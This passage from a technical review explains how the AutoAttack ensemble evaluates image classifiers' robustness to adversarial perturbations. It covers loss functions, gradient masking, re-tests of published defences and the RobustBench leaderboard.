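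Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. All the attacks used the same number of steps and restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy over the models for Auto-PGD and for the PGD version that most often did best. The margin loss is Square Attack's with the sign reversed, so the attack increases it.

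| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR loss | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The new step rule lowers the average by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the loss. With Auto-PGD, changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowers it by more than five points. Auto-PGD's main advantage over PGD is that it doesn't require tuning the step size, since the best of the six versions varied from model to model.

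Auto-PGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, and on 35 with DLR. It mostly lost on models where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models mask their gradients, so that PGD with such large steps works as a kind of informed random search. Auto-PGD starts with steps that large but shrinks them when the loss stops rising.

### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

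Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities that a network computes from its logits. Written in terms of the logits z, it is

CE = −z_y + log( sum over j of exp(z_j) )

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + sum over i ≠ y of p_i · ∇z_i

where p_i is the probability of class i. If the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so all the terms in the gradient are tiny.

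Suppose a model with four classes gives the logits 10, 7, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are then about 95.0%, 4.7%, 0.2% and 0.01%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change their order, so the model still gives the same answer for every image. But the probability of the runner-up is now about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰, and the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds the runner-up's probability to 0 and the correct class's to 1, and the gradient becomes exactly zero.

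Under ℓ∞, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a very small gradient would not hinder the attack. But a gradient of zero has no sign, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. The multiplication has therefore made the model look robust to this attack without making it any harder to fool.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon, Haim and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack far more effective, although it doesn't change any of the model's predictions.

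A better step rule doesn't solve this problem. On the full test set, the model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and the original logits left a robust accuracy of 79.67%. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced robust accuracy to 41.16%.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids probabilities altogether:

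DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and z₍₃₎ the third highest. For the logits 10, 7, 4 and 1, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong.

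The numerator of the DLR loss is the margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner had already used in attacks. The margin loss also avoids probabilities, but it grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask its gradient. The two losses did about equally well on most of the 43 models, but the margin loss fell up to 21 percentage points behind DLR, while DLR was never more than 5 points behind the margin loss.

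The denominator also affects which changes raise the loss. If the second logit rises from 7 to 9 and the third stays at 4, DLR rises from −0.5 to about −0.17. If the second and third both rise to 9, DLR falls to −1, even though the margin has shrunk by the same amount. For a given margin, the loss is therefore higher when only one rival class has a logit close to that of the correct class.

DLR corrects for the scale of the logits, but it doesn't help when their gradient is zero. In the earlier example of a model that rounds its input, the logits are flat almost everywhere, so DLR is flat too.

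AutoAttack's standard version uses a targeted form of the loss, which tries to raise one chosen class t above the correct one:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-highest class. With the old denominator, the loss for that target would be −(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) = −1 wherever the model is right, so its gradient there would be zero. With the new denominator, the loss in the example is −6/7.5 = −0.8 and can change with the input.

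### Ballot classifiers with two classes

DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs at least four. A model with two classes has no third logit. Dividing by the gap between the two logits instead wouldn't work, because the loss would again be −1 wherever the model is right.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, encountered this problem with classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a US ballot. They trained six kinds of model on scanned bubbles, with no defences against attack. One training set contained only clearly blank or filled bubbles, and a larger one added artificial borderline marks.

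Gradients vanished in several of these models. The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy loss on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that each model classified correctly. On ResNet-20, a small convolutional network trained on the clear bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. A simpler convolutional network had zero gradients for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the blank ones, and a linear model had no zero gradients.

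The cause was again rounding. For one borderline mark, ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The second class should have had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the calculation returned zero. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, and its second probability, about 10⁻¹⁶, was large enough to give a gradient. Some Nvidia chips use a less precise number format by default, which can make zeros more common, but Mahmood and colleagues also reproduced the problem in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

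Keeping only DLR's numerator, the margin loss, fixed the attack. The table compares Auto-PGD under the two losses on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles for each model. CaiT is a vision transformer, a different kind of network from ResNet.

| Model and training set | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
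| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | DLR numerator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | DLR numerator | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| CaiT, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| CaiT, with borderline marks | DLR numerator | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 9.2% | 0% |

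The cross-entropy results for ResNet-20 cannot be right. At 255/255, the attacker can turn a blank bubble into any picture, including a filled bubble, yet the attack still fails on most images. For the model trained with borderline marks, robust accuracy also rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows, even though a larger budget allows every change a smaller one does. The two losses give almost identical results on CaiT.

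The masking didn't distort every figure. At budgets of 8/255 or less, where Mahmood and colleagues judged the changes imperceptible, attacks with either loss failed to break the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles. The researchers believe they were the first to observe vanishing gradients in undefended classifiers. If so, an evaluator cannot assume that a model has usable gradients just because it has no defence.

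### FAB and the nearest boundary

Croce and Hein had published the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack separately. FAB looks for the adversarial example closest to the original image, and AutoAttack then checks whether that distance is within the budget ε. Auto-PGD and Square Attack accept any adversarial example within the budget.

As Melis, Scionis and colleagues outline in *Less is More?*, a study of AutoAttack's components, FAB starts at the original image or at a random point nearby. It then repeats these steps:

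1. Treat the boundary between the correct class and each other class as flat, and estimate the distance to it.
2. Move towards the nearest boundary, with a pull back towards the original image.
3. If the model misclassifies the new point, record it if it is the closest adversarial example so far, then move part of the way back to the original and continue.

Under ℓ2, the estimated distance to the boundary with class k is

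distance = | z_y − z_k | / ‖ ∇z_y − ∇z_k ‖

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the rate at which the gap can close. Under ℓ∞, this rate is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a logit gap of 3 to "dog", which can close at a rate of 6, and a gap of 6 to "bus", which can close at a rate of 20. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so FAB moves towards "bus", even though "dog" has the higher logit.

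Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction by 100, so the distance stays the same. FAB can therefore still work on models where the cross-entropy gradient has vanished. But it needs gradients of the logits, so it fails on a staircase model.

FAB looks for the smallest change that works, so its adversarial examples lie on or very near the boundary. If a model's behaviour varies even slightly between runs, such an image can end up back on the correct side. For this reason, Croce and Hein did not run FAB on three of the six randomised models they tested, and on the other three it did far worse than Auto-PGD. Raising the cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the image has crossed the boundary. AutoAttack keeps an untargeted cross-entropy attack partly because that attack worked best on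 randomised defences.

### Nine targets and 5,000 queries

For each image, the targeted attacks aim in turn at the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

AutoAttack limits FAB to nine target classes mainly to reduce computation. The untargeted version computes the gradient of every logit at every step, which is practical with ten classes but takes too much time and memory with a thousand. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and the target, so the time and memory for each run don't grow with the number of classes.

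Targeted runs also usually found more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Targeted Auto-PGD with DLR left a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, by up to 12.48 percentage points. Targeted FAB did better on 29 of the 32 models where both versions could run. The comparison somewhat favoured the targeted versions, which had nine runs per image while the untargeted ones had five. On MNIST the untargeted versions usually did better, but Croce and Hein accepted this because Square Attack was stronger than either there.

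AutoAttack runs Square Attack once, with a limit of 5,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues had designed the schedule that shrinks the square for a limit of 10,000. AutoAttack keeps that schedule unchanged, so it never reaches the last two reductions, after 6,000 and 8,000 rounds. The square initially covers a fraction p = 0.8 of the image. On a CIFAR-10 image, its side shrinks from 29 pixels to 4, whereas the full schedule would shrink it to 2.

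### What fixed settings cost

The person who tunes an attack often also designed the defence, and readers cannot easily tell how hard they tried to break it. Fixed settings remove this tuning and make results from different papers easier to compare.

One drawback of the ensemble is wasted computation. Melis and colleagues added AutoAttack's attacks one at a time and measured the results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. They used three models from a public collection of robust models and a fourth whose defence relies on obfuscated gradients. The table shows the share of images broken and the total running time on one graphics card for one of the robust models, a WideResNet, and for the obfuscated model. These runs used neither random starting points nor expectation over transformation.

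| Attacks run | WideResNet, broken | Time | Obfuscated model, broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 74 s | 64.3% | 22 s |
| + Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 32.2% | 556 s | 75.6% | 193 s |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 1,258 s | 75.6% | 359 s |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 2,449 s | 86.5% | 672 s |

On the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack took more than three quarters of the time and broke no further images. Results on the other two robust models were almost the same. On the obfuscated model, Square Attack broke another 10.9% of the images. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra attacks aren't worth the extra time on standard robust models. That is reasonable if the evaluator already knows that the gradients are sound, but AutoAttack exists largely because evaluators often don't know this. The case for dropping FAB is stronger, since it added almost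 nothing on any of the four models. But four models are a small sample, and FAB was the strongest single attack on the Wang and Zhang model, where it left 31.19% robust accuracy, compared with 33.61% for targeted DLR.

Fixed settings can also stop an attack too early. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, AutoAttack's single run of Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 88.56%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 88.50%. Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 88.25% with 50 longer runs of Square Attack alone. The difference here is only a quarter of a percentage point, but a defence that slows the search could make it much larger.

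AutoAttack's more serious weakness is that it makes no use of what the evaluator knows about the defence. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size according to the loss, but it won't replace an unusable component or switch to a loss suited to the defence. Designers also know in advance which attacks will be run on their model. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

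### Versions and warnings

Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the guide to their public code, describe three ready-made versions:

| Version | Auto-PGD | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy, one run; targeted DLR, nine targets | Nine targets | 5,000 queries |
| Plus | Cross-entropy and untargeted DLR, five restarts each; targeted DLR, nine targets | Untargeted, five restarts; nine targets | 5,000 queries |
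| Rand | Cross-entropy and untargeted DLR, one run each, with gradients averaged over 20 passes | None | None |

"AutoAttack" alone normally means the standard version, which Croce and Hein changed in August 2020. They replaced the untargeted forms of DLR and FAB with targeted ones to make the evaluation faster and more accurate and to handle datasets with many classes. Results from early 2020 may therefore come from a different set of attacks. A version for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, followed in March 2021. Users can also assemble a custom version, but they lose the advantage of fixed settings.

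The rand version is for models with random components and averages using the expectation over transformation described earlier. It contains no black-box attack. In their 2020 tests of randomised defences, Croce and Hein included a modified Square Attack that kept a change only if it lowered the loss on average over 20 passes. Each step therefore took much more computation, so they allowed only 1,000 steps, and the attack did poorly. On one randomised model it left 78.61% robust accuracy, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 48.81%. Omitting Square Attack greatly reduces computation, but both remaining attacks depend on gradients, so a randomised model that also masks its gradients can pass the test.

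In September 2021 Croce and Hein added automatic checks for models on which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. The software now looks for several warning signs:

- The model gives different outputs for the same image, so the rand version may be more suitable.
- The outputs look like probabilities. AutoAttack expects logits, and probabilities that have already rounded to 1 and 0 leave DLR with no gradient to follow.
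- The model runs an optimisation procedure while it classifies an image, which can make its gradients hard to compute.
- The model has too few classes for nine targets, as the ballot classifiers do.
- Square Attack breaks images that all three gradient-based attacks missed.

The last check automates the comparison between black-box and white-box attacks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. It can run only at the end, because Square Attack comes last and runs only on the images still classified correctly after the other three attacks. The software logs its warnings without changing the robust accuracy, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether there were any.

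## Re-testing 49 published defences in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers to see how it performs without tuning. Most of the papers had recently appeared at leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same image. Croce and Hein tested the rest, which had random components, separately.

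### Where the models came from

The original researchers had published 42 of the 49 models online and supplied four more on request. Croce and Hein retrained the other three from the researchers' code. Some researchers did not reply or could not provide a model or code, so the sample leaves out some defences that outsiders could not check.

| Dataset | Norm | Budgets and number of models |
|---|---|---|
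| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 (25), 0.031 (3), 0.02 (2), 4/255 (1) |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 (2) |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 (9) |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 (1) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 (5) |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 3 (1) |

The re-tests used the whole test set for every dataset except ImageNet, for which they used 1,000 images. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, so a difference of a fraction of a point from their reported results may come from the choice of images.

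### Small overestimates and large ones

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack measured 52.84% and the paper reported 52.81%. Qin and colleagues ran 200 steps of a PGD variant with 180 restarts, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks take at most 1,900 in total.

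The figure fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those. For the other 36 models, the median fall was about 2.9 points and the largest was 9.15.

A defence's robust accuracy can fall by a few points in re-testing even if the defence has no flaw. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein list a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced this to 44.75%, and the full ensemble reduced it to 44.04%. Most of the difference therefore came from a more thorough search with the usual loss.

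Of the 13 models with large falls, six ended at about 1% or less. Five others, all trained with variants of adversarial training, lost between 23 and 40 points but still ended between 27% and 37%. Of the remaining two, a centre-loss model with adversarial training fell from 55.0% to 43.48%, and a network with an activation function designed to disrupt gradients fell from 52.4% to 18.50%.

These errors changed which defences looked best. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, adversarial interpolation training had the highest published figure, 68.7%, followed by a form of bilateral adversarial training at 66.9%. Under AutoAttack, the two models ranked 17th and 22nd, both below the older model by Mądry and colleagues.

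### Six models, attack by attack

The results of the separate attacks help explain why a published figure was wrong. One useful comparison is Mądry and colleagues' model, which uses ordinary adversarial training. Five other defences use different ideas:

- Centre loss: Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, choose a fixed point for each class in the space of the network's internal features. They train the network to place each image near the point for its class.
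- Ensemble diversity: an earlier paper by largely the same group trains three networks as a model ensemble and rewards them for giving different scores to the wrong classes.
- Level sets: Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, control the position of the surfaces on which a network's output has a given value. A classifier's decision boundary is one such surface.
- Image-like gradients: Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, train a classifier so that its gradients with respect to the pixels resemble an image.
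- Radial basis mapping: Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, pass the features at each layer through bell-shaped functions of their distance from a set of centres.

The table gives the robust accuracy that each attack left.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
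|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Centre loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Ensemble diversity | 30.4% | 0.18% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 88.55% | 0.00% |
| Level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Image-like gradients | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Radial basis mapping (MNIST) | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

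All the models are for CIFAR-10 except the last, which is for MNIST. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for adversarial training, centre loss and image-like gradients, 0.031 for level sets, 0.02 for ensemble diversity and 0.3 for the MNIST model.

On the adversarially trained model, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other and Square Attack does worse, as an evaluator would expect if the gradients are sound. On each of the other models, at least one attack fails badly.

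### Why the centre-loss tests failed

Pang and colleagues argue that ordinary cross-entropy training lets the features of a class scatter, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. If the features were packed closely together, each image would have more neighbours from which the network could learn robust behaviour. Their loss is

L = ½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

where z is the image's feature vector and μ_y is the centre for the correct class. The centres are all equally far from the origin and as widely separated in angle as possible. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. The network assigns each image to the nearest centre.

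Tramèr and colleagues found that, in a model trained this way, the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Gaps this large make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, which explains why Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 89.48%.

The vanishing gradient doesn't fully explain the published 31.4%. Tramèr and colleagues describe the original tests as attacks on cross-entropy, but Pang and colleagues say they adapted PGD to their own loss. Their untargeted attack pushed an image's features away from the correct centre, but not necessarily closer to a wrong one. Suppose two centres lie at −10 and +10 on a line, and an image whose correct centre is +10 has its feature at 11. Moving the feature to 20 raises the loss from 0.5 to 50, but +10 is still the nearest centre.

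An appendix to the paper recommends a better objective for causing a misclassification, which also pulls the features towards the nearest wrong centre. Pang and colleagues used it only in Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which searches for the smallest change that succeeds. The defence's results against that attack were less impressive. On a smaller network, the centre loss raised the average size of the change from 0.07 to 0.17, while adversarial training raised it to 0.68.

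Pang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking with SPSA, which estimates gradients from scores. On the smaller network, accuracy fell from 57% to 41% and then 37% as they increased the number of samples per step. They took this fall towards the white-box accuracy as evidence that the robustness was real. But SPSA and PGD used the same objective, so both could fail for the same reason.

Tramèr and colleagues instead tried moving the features towards each wrong centre in turn, which reduced accuracy to less than 0.5% at ε = 0.031. Pang and colleagues' targeted PGD had also moved features towards a wrong centre, but it left accuracy at 34.4% on the larger network. Trying every wrong class may account for much of the difference.

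### Other reasons for the overestimates

For the diversity ensemble, Tramèr and colleagues found nothing in the training method that should mask gradients. The original PGD tests had used only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so an attack that started from the original image could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went in the same direction.

Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages, starting from a published accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. The images still classified correctly required a different attack, which starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeated runs of that attack reduced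 accuracy to zero.

While revising their paper, Atzmon and colleagues found that their level-set models, which resisted PGD with cross-entropy, lost their advantage over other methods under PGD with the margin loss. They attributed this to the large gradients that their training creates at the decision boundary. Because of the margin-loss test, their published CIFAR-10 figure is much closer to AutoAttack's than it would have been with cross-entropy alone. The gap was larger for their MNIST model, with a published figure of 97.35% and a result of 90.85% under AutoAttack.

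The original test of the model with image-like gradients may have been too weak. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps and five restarts reduced the model's accuracy to 1.89%, so breaking it did not require a new loss or an adaptive step size. But Croce and Hein had retrained the model, which could explain some of the difference from the published 15.5%.

They also retrained the radial basis model, but it has not been established why its accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. The cross-entropy loss was clearly part of the problem in their tests, because PGD left about 20% accuracy with cross-entropy at every step size they tried and none with the margin loss. Square Attack also fooled the model on every image it had classified correctly, so an evaluator could have discovered the weakness without using gradients.

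The results for the five variants of adversarial training that lost 23 points or more are harder to explain. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left these models with 57% to 71% accuracy, while targeted DLR left them with 30% to 38%. Rounding in the cross-entropy calculation cannot fully explain this gap, because Auto-PGD with the margin loss still left 52% to 64%, even with five restarts.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes one way a margin attack can fail even when its gradients haven't vanished. The margin loss rises when a wrong class's logit rises or the correct class's logit falls, and its gradient is the sum of these two effects. If one effect is much stronger, it can pull the attack in a poor direction. Suppose that increasing an input value lowers the correct class's logit by 3 and the wrong class's by 1. The loss rises by 2, so the attack increases the value. If the correct class's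 logit then levels off, the attack can end at an input the model still classifies correctly, although decreasing the value would have raised the wrong class's logit enough to fool the model. Targeted DLR might avoid some of these failures by trying several wrong classes, but Croce and Hein's results don't show whether imbalanced gradients caused the five overestimates.

### What Square Attack contributed

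Croce and Hein state that Square Attack alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 17 of the 49 models, although their tables show only 16. Auto-PGD gave a lower figure for 45 models with the targeted DLR loss and for 21 with cross-entropy, and FAB did so for 39.

Nine of Square Attack's successes were on MNIST, where it gave the lowest robust accuracy of any single attack on every model, tying with targeted DLR on the radial basis model. On the other eight models, it beat the best gradient-based attack by 0.6 to 5.6 points. The full ensemble improved on Square Attack alone by less than 0.2 points on all nine.

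Outside MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on only one of 40 models, the network with the gradient-disrupting activation function. It reduced that model's accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for the best gradient-based attack. On CIFAR-10 models with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under Square Attack was usually 6 to 11 percentage points higher than under the full ensemble. On the ℓ∞ ImageNet model, it was 19 points higher.

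Croce and Hein also measured how badly each attack could fail. The table shows the largest gap between each attack and the strongest single attack on the same model.

| Attack | Largest gap | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.5 points | Centre loss |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 11.9 points | Gradient-disrupting activation function |
| FAB | 58.8 points | Gradient-disrupting activation function |
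| Square Attack | 88.5 points | Ensemble diversity |

The paper's text reports a gap of 70 points for Square Attack, which is roughly its result on the model with image-like gradients, but a table in the appendix shows a larger failure. Targeted DLR was clearly the most reliable component. Square Attack was valuable because it worked on the model where all the gradient-based attacks had trouble, though its results on other models could be far too high.

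This also limits Square Attack's use as a warning. On the centre-loss model, its 35.82% was far below the 89.48% from Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which is strong evidence that the gradient attack had failed. But it was above the published 31.4%, so someone who compared it only with that figure would have seen the usual pattern of a white-box attack beating a black-box one.

### Defences with random components

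Croce and Hein ran nine tests on six randomised CIFAR-10 models from three papers. In every test, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure, by more than 10 percentage points in seven and by more than 25 in three.

| Defence | Budget | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy model ensemble (Wang, Shi and Osher) | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% |
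| ME-Net | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% |

Because these models' predictions vary between runs, Croce and Hein classified each adversarial example five times. For each image, they kept the example that fooled the model most often, and they averaged the accuracy over the five runs. They used 1,000 images for ME-Net, which is slow to run, and the whole test set for the other models.

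ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, discards a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its designers used BPDA to get past the reconstruction and repeated the attack from several starting points, but they did not average the gradient over different random selections. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack, accuracy was 35% for the ordinary version and 50% for the one with adversarial training. Averaging the gradient over 40 selections reduced these figures to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%, so adding ME-Net lowered the measured accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used during training was too weak to make the network much more robust.

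JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues, trains one network both to classify images and to model which images are likely. Each version is numbered by how many random refinement steps it applies to an image before classifying it. Randomness had little effect on these models, so Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging and reused the same adversarial examples on the other two versions. The published figures for JEM are approximate because Croce and Hein had to extrapolate them from the original paper's tables.

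Croce and Hein averaged over 20 passes in Square Attack only for the noisy model ensemble. They used the ordinary version of the attack on JEM and did not run Square Attack on ME-Net. In all seven tests that included Square Attack, accuracy under it was higher than the published figure. On JEM-0 at 8/255, accuracy was 73.12% under Square Attack and 7.19% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

### Which defences held up

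The strongest CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 all used adversarial training or a closely related method. Carmon and colleagues' model, trained with additional unlabelled images, kept 59.53% accuracy under attack, compared with a reported 62.5%. Alayrac and colleagues' model also used extra unlabelled data and kept 56.03%, only 0.27 points below its published figure. Hendrycks and colleagues' model, pre-trained on other data, kept 54.92%. Mądry and colleagues' model used neither extra data nor pre-training and kept 44.04%.

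The five CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2 robustness also held up well, losing between 0.09 and 3.92 points. The choice of loss made little difference on these models.

These figures are still upper bounds. On MNIST, however, the most robust model came with a proof that at least 93.32% of test images have no adversarial example within the budget. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two.

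## RobustBench and how close the ensemble comes to the true figure

Croce and Hein's re-tests covered the defences available in 2020. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard to keep such a comparison up to date. It ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which the maintainers run themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. They also offer many of the models for download, which gives attack developers a broad set of targets. Until then, researchers had mostly tried new attacks on two well-known adversarially trained models per dataset, and some attacks may have become fitted to those models.

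### What the leaderboard accepts

RobustBench tests every model against a white-box attacker whose perturbations are limited to 8/255 under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.5 under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ on ImageNet. For ImageNet, the maintainers use a fixed random selection of 5,000 images, because attacking all 50,000 validation images would take too long.

A model must also meet three conditions:

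- Its gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general. This excludes models that round their inputs, such as those with thermometer encoding.
- It must give the same output every time it receives the same image.
- It must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defense-GAN breaks this rule.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust. Testing them properly requires an attack designed for each defence, which nobody can standardise. The maintainers excluded these defences to keep the figures reliable, and they acknowledge that this could discourage research on them. It also means that AutoAttack's record on the leaderboard comes from models it is suited to testing.

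AutoAttack's figure isn't final, because anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard then shows the lowest known robust accuracy beside AutoAttack's. In late 2020 the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, instead replaced AutoAttack's figure with the lower one. It had done so for five CIFAR-10 models, lowering their figures by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points.

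The maintainers also flag a model if Square Attack lowers its robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks have run. In 2021 the only flagged model was the network with the gradient-disrupting activation function.

### The current leaders

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) examined the 186 adversarially trained models on the four main leaderboards. The table shows the top model on each.

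| Leaderboard | Models | Leader's accuracy without attack | Leader's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method Amini and colleagues published in 2024 that modifies a trained network's internal features. The best CIFAR-10 figure under ℓ∞ has risen by more than nine points since late 2020, when it was 65.87%. The newest model on any of the leaderboards dates from 2024, and better models may exist elsewhere.

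### Attacks that go lower

AutoAttack is slow. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics card to test a medium-sized CIFAR-10 model, and the largest recent models take more than 100 hours. Several groups have therefore looked for attacks that need less computation, and most of these attacks also find a few adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) makes better use of restarts. An existing method gives every class a random weight between −1 and 1, then alters the image to raise the weighted sum of the logits before the main attack. On 11 defended models, the weights that led to success were unevenly distributed, in a pattern that differed from model to model. With some models, it helped to start by raising the correct class's logit. Adaptive Auto Attack records which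 weights worked in the first round and favours similar ones afterwards.

It also stops attacking the images on which it has made the least progress. These images still count as correctly classified, so the result remains an upper bound on robust accuracy. Liu, Cheng and colleagues report that it found a lower robust accuracy than existing methods did on every one of nearly 50 models, with about a tenth of the iterations on average.

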